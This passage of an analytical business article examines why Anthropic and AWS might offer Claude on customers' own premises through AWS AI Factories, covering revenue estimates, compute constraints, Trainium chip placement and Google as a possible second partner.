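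Google could be a natural second partner for on-site Claude because it already sells Claude in its cloud, owns a large stake in Anthropic and has a product for running Gemini on sites with no outside connection. If Claude appeared on Google's on-site machines in 2027, that would show that AWS had no permanent exclusive right. If it didn't, exclusivity would be only one possible explanation. Google might prefer to sell Gemini there, or Anthropic might refuse to put its weights on a site where nobody could switch them off remotely.

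### What Anthropic is likely to want from the arrangement

Neither company has explained its commercial reasons in detail, so the rest is inference from their finances and products.

Сизов suggests the most obvious reason for Anthropic to take part, which is to win customers who would otherwise run open-weight models on their own sites. The direct income may be small at first. If fifty customers each paid Anthropic $20 million a year for on-site Claude (an invented figure), the total would be $1 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so this would add about 1.5%.

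The indirect effect could be larger. A bank has plenty of work that it is allowed to run in the cloud, such as advertising and software development. If it has to use an open-weight model for its loan files, its engineers will learn that model and write their tests for it, and they may decide to use it for everything else. Offering Claude for the sensitive tenth of the work may therefore protect Anthropic's sales for the rest. Knight reports a related view from John Furrier, an analyst at theCUBE Research, who thinks open-weight models let buyers avoid paying for expensive models they don't need. TheCUBE is a paid media partner of the AWS conference, but this view does not favor AWS's partners.

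Anthropic is also short of computing capacity. It spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its costs rose faster than its sales. If Anthropic simply receives a fee for each use of Claude in an AI Factory, it can serve these customers without renting more capacity.

AI Factories could create a conflict between AWS and Anthropic, because AWS can't use a Trainium chip installed at a bank to deliver the five gigawatts it has offered Anthropic. Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as soon as it was ready. A few AI Factories would have little effect on that supply, but a few hundred large ones might reduce it noticeably.

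### What AWS is likely to want

AWS earns money from an AI Factory in more ways than Anthropic does. It can charge for the machines, the network, the storage and the technicians, and also keep some of what the customer pays for Claude. An AI Factory customer is also unlikely to leave quickly.

Claude makes the equipment easier to sell because many banks want a good model that can read their loan files, and few want accelerators for their own sake.

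Claude could also help AWS place Trainium in buildings where the customer would otherwise have insisted on Nvidia. Customers care which chip they get when they write their own AI software, because they have to adapt the software to the chip. If they only send prompts to Bedrock, they have nothing to adapt and may never notice which chip produced the answer. AWS could then use whichever chip was cheaper or easier to obtain, which would often be its own.

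This theory depends on AWS running on-site Claude on Trainium, and AWS hasn't said that it does. A customer may also ask for Nvidia systems to run its own programs. An order for an AI Factory with only Nvidia chips would still be good business for AWS, but it wouldn't increase the use of Trainium.

AWS takes less risk than Anthropic on the customer's choice of model. If a customer decides after a year that an OpenAI model or Ergo does its work better and switches to it, Anthropic would lose the customer, but AWS would still get paid for the machines and Amazon would lose a little on its Anthropic shares.
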